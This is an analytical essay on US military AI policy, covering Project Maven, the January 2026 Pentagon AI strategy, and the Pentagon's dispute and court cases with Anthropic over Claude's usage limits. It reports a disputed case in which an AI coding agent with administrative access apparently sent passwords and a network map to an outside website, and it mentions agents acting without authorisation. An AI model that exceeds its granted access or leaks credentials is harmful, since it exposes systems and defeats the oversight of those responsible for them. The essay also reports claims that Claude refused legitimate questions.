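By April 2018 the American military was using AI meant to identify targets faster in Iraq and Syria, according to the Congressional Research Service's report to Congress, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). Google was then working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone video. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to withdraw from the project. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

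The employees objected to helping with war at all, much as Wiener had in 1947, and they wrote to Google rather than the Pentagon. Google did what they asked because it could easily do without the contract. A university laboratory that depended on ARPA's money in the 1960s could not have made the same choice. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, so the protest mainly changed who did the work.

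DARPA was meanwhile paying for research on some of the problems JASON had described. Its Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017, funded work on learning programs that could give users reasons for their answers. Buchanan had proposed almost the same remedy to Weizenbaum in 1976. DARPA also funded research, through its Assured Autonomy programme, on ways to show that a machine stays safe while it keeps learning. Both programmes treated a danger as an engineering problem, which a research agency is well placed to work on.

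### The strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed the department's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. He called military AI a race and told officials that "speed wins". He told them to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of public release, and to give three million civilian and military staff access to such models. One of his seven leading projects would use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", a much more ambitious plan than the Navy's battle manager of 1983.

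In the strategy, Hegseth addressed control unusually directly, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people want. He may have meant only that models sometimes follow instructions badly. Even so, he acknowledged a form of Wiener's problem and judged it less important than falling behind.

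The judgement could be right. A country that waits for perfect machines may lose to one that does not, and soldiers can die because help came late as well as because a program failed. But Hegseth did not say how anyone had compared the two risks, and the answer surely depends on the use, since a bad meeting summary does little harm and an attack on the wrong target cannot be undone.

He also listed testing and certification among potential "blockers" and set up a monthly board with the power to waive requirements not set by statute. The directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, not statute. The strategy does not mention the directive, and it is unclear from the text whether the board could waive any of it.

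Hegseth's AI-acceleration memo rejected "utopian idealism" and told officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. It did not repeal the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, one of which requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The headline of Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) therefore overstated the change. Annett and Giordano of the National Defense University, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, saw the rapid adoption of commercial models as changing who makes decisions.

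Later in 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had acted without authorisation, and some company leaders called for a slower pace. The department's strategy predates these disclosures, so it cannot be a response to them.

### Which warnings the rules cover

The public rules cover the four kinds of warning very unevenly.

| Warning | What the rules require | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
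| Loss of control | Tests for unexpected behaviour, and a way to switch the weapon off | Only weapons, and no cyber systems |
| War at machine speed | Human judgment, and limits on the time and area of an attack | No minimum time to decide, and lighter review for fast defences |
| Surveillance and concentrated power | Nothing in the weapons directive | Left to general law |
| Unreliable software | Realistic testing and later monitoring | The 2026 strategy treats testing as a possible obstacle |

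Reliability is the best-covered concern, probably because generals and critics both want weapons that work. The gap in the first row matters more than it did in 2012 because the directive excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon, and commercial AI agents in offices or on networks usually fall into one of those two categories.

IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* summarises a *WIRED* investigation into a disputed case from October 2026. A contractor had reportedly connected a personal AI coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon network, where it ran with administrative access for about two months. It appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture, the contractor's firm, said that independent investigators had found the allegations without merit. The Pentagon declined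 to comment on the state of the systems. If the report is accurate, a person created the danger by giving the agent access. The weapons directive would not have applied, but computer security rules might have prevented it.

On surveillance, the department holds that it may use AI in any way the law allows. In his strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, but one supplier refused.

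### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was already using Claude on classified systems. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes this wording from the later court opinion. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused two days later.

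On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department's information chief ordered staff to remove it within 180 days. The decision also barred other contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the removal was nearly complete for classified work.

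#### The department's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, explained the department's view on television on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reprints his remarks. He said that Anthropic would not allow its software to be used for battle management or weapons development. Since the department's suppliers include weapons makers, he considered a product they can't use for weapons a risk to the supply chain.

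His description of the terms is broader than the two prohibitions the court described. An arms manufacturer can hardly build its business on Claude if Anthropic forbids all weapons work, but most manufacturers could use it for most of what they do if Anthropic forbids only weapons that kill without a person's decision.

The department's second argument was about reliability. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) records the department's fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The warning about relying on software in critical uses is an old one, but here the sponsor is making it against the developer. The fear is reasonable,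 because a commander who depends on a machine needs to know beforehand what it won't do.

Anthropic's terms also raise a question of principle, because they would forbid some weapons that the government's procedures allow. Under the department's directive, an autonomous weapon that passes its reviews is lawful. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and few people would want every supplier to set its own limits on a war.

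#### Anthropic's case

Amodei said he was concerned that the military could use Anthropic's products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The company's limit on surveillance addresses a danger that the weapons directive does not cover. Weizenbaum had feared that speech recognition would be used for surveillance, but he could only ask scientists not to build it, whereas Anthropic built its product and tried to restrict the military's use of it by contract.

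In court the company argued that the department was punishing it for its opinions, and that Congress had written the supply chain law for hostile foreign actors. Someone who thinks the department was free to stop buying Claude could still agree with part of its argument. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys elsewhere, but the department also told its other suppliers to avoid the company.

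#### Two courts, two answers

The department had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on one of the laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she ruled the designation invalid under that law and found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

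On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department on the other law. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would add more. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version after delivery, but the court found it enough that the company trained the model and might in theory send updates. The dissenting judge read the law as requiring malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

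In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its supporters include Leon Panetta, who was Secretary of Defense when the department issued its first directive on autonomous weapons (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank allied with President Trump backed the Pentagon, citing the company's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Developers who warn about their product risk having the warning used against them.

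#### Who sets the terms

In 1963 Licklider could tell MIT what he expected in return for ARPA's money, but in 2026 Anthropic set the conditions, and the Pentagon, as a customer, had to accept them or go without. Wiener's refusal in 1947 was symbolic because the government already owned his report. Anthropic still controlled what it was refusing, and the department needed months to replace Claude. The military went on using Claude in its operations against Iran after the talks had failed, according to a CNBC report summarised by Freedom Bunker.

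The customer still had considerable power. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that figure. Its share sale showed that it could afford to refuse, but a smaller company with the same scruples might not survive losing every defence contractor as a customer.

The government asked the full court on 18 November to let the ruling stand, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) noted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018, and thought it would probably agree to rehear the case. Until it does, the department may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, although other parts of the federal government can still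 buy it under this ruling.
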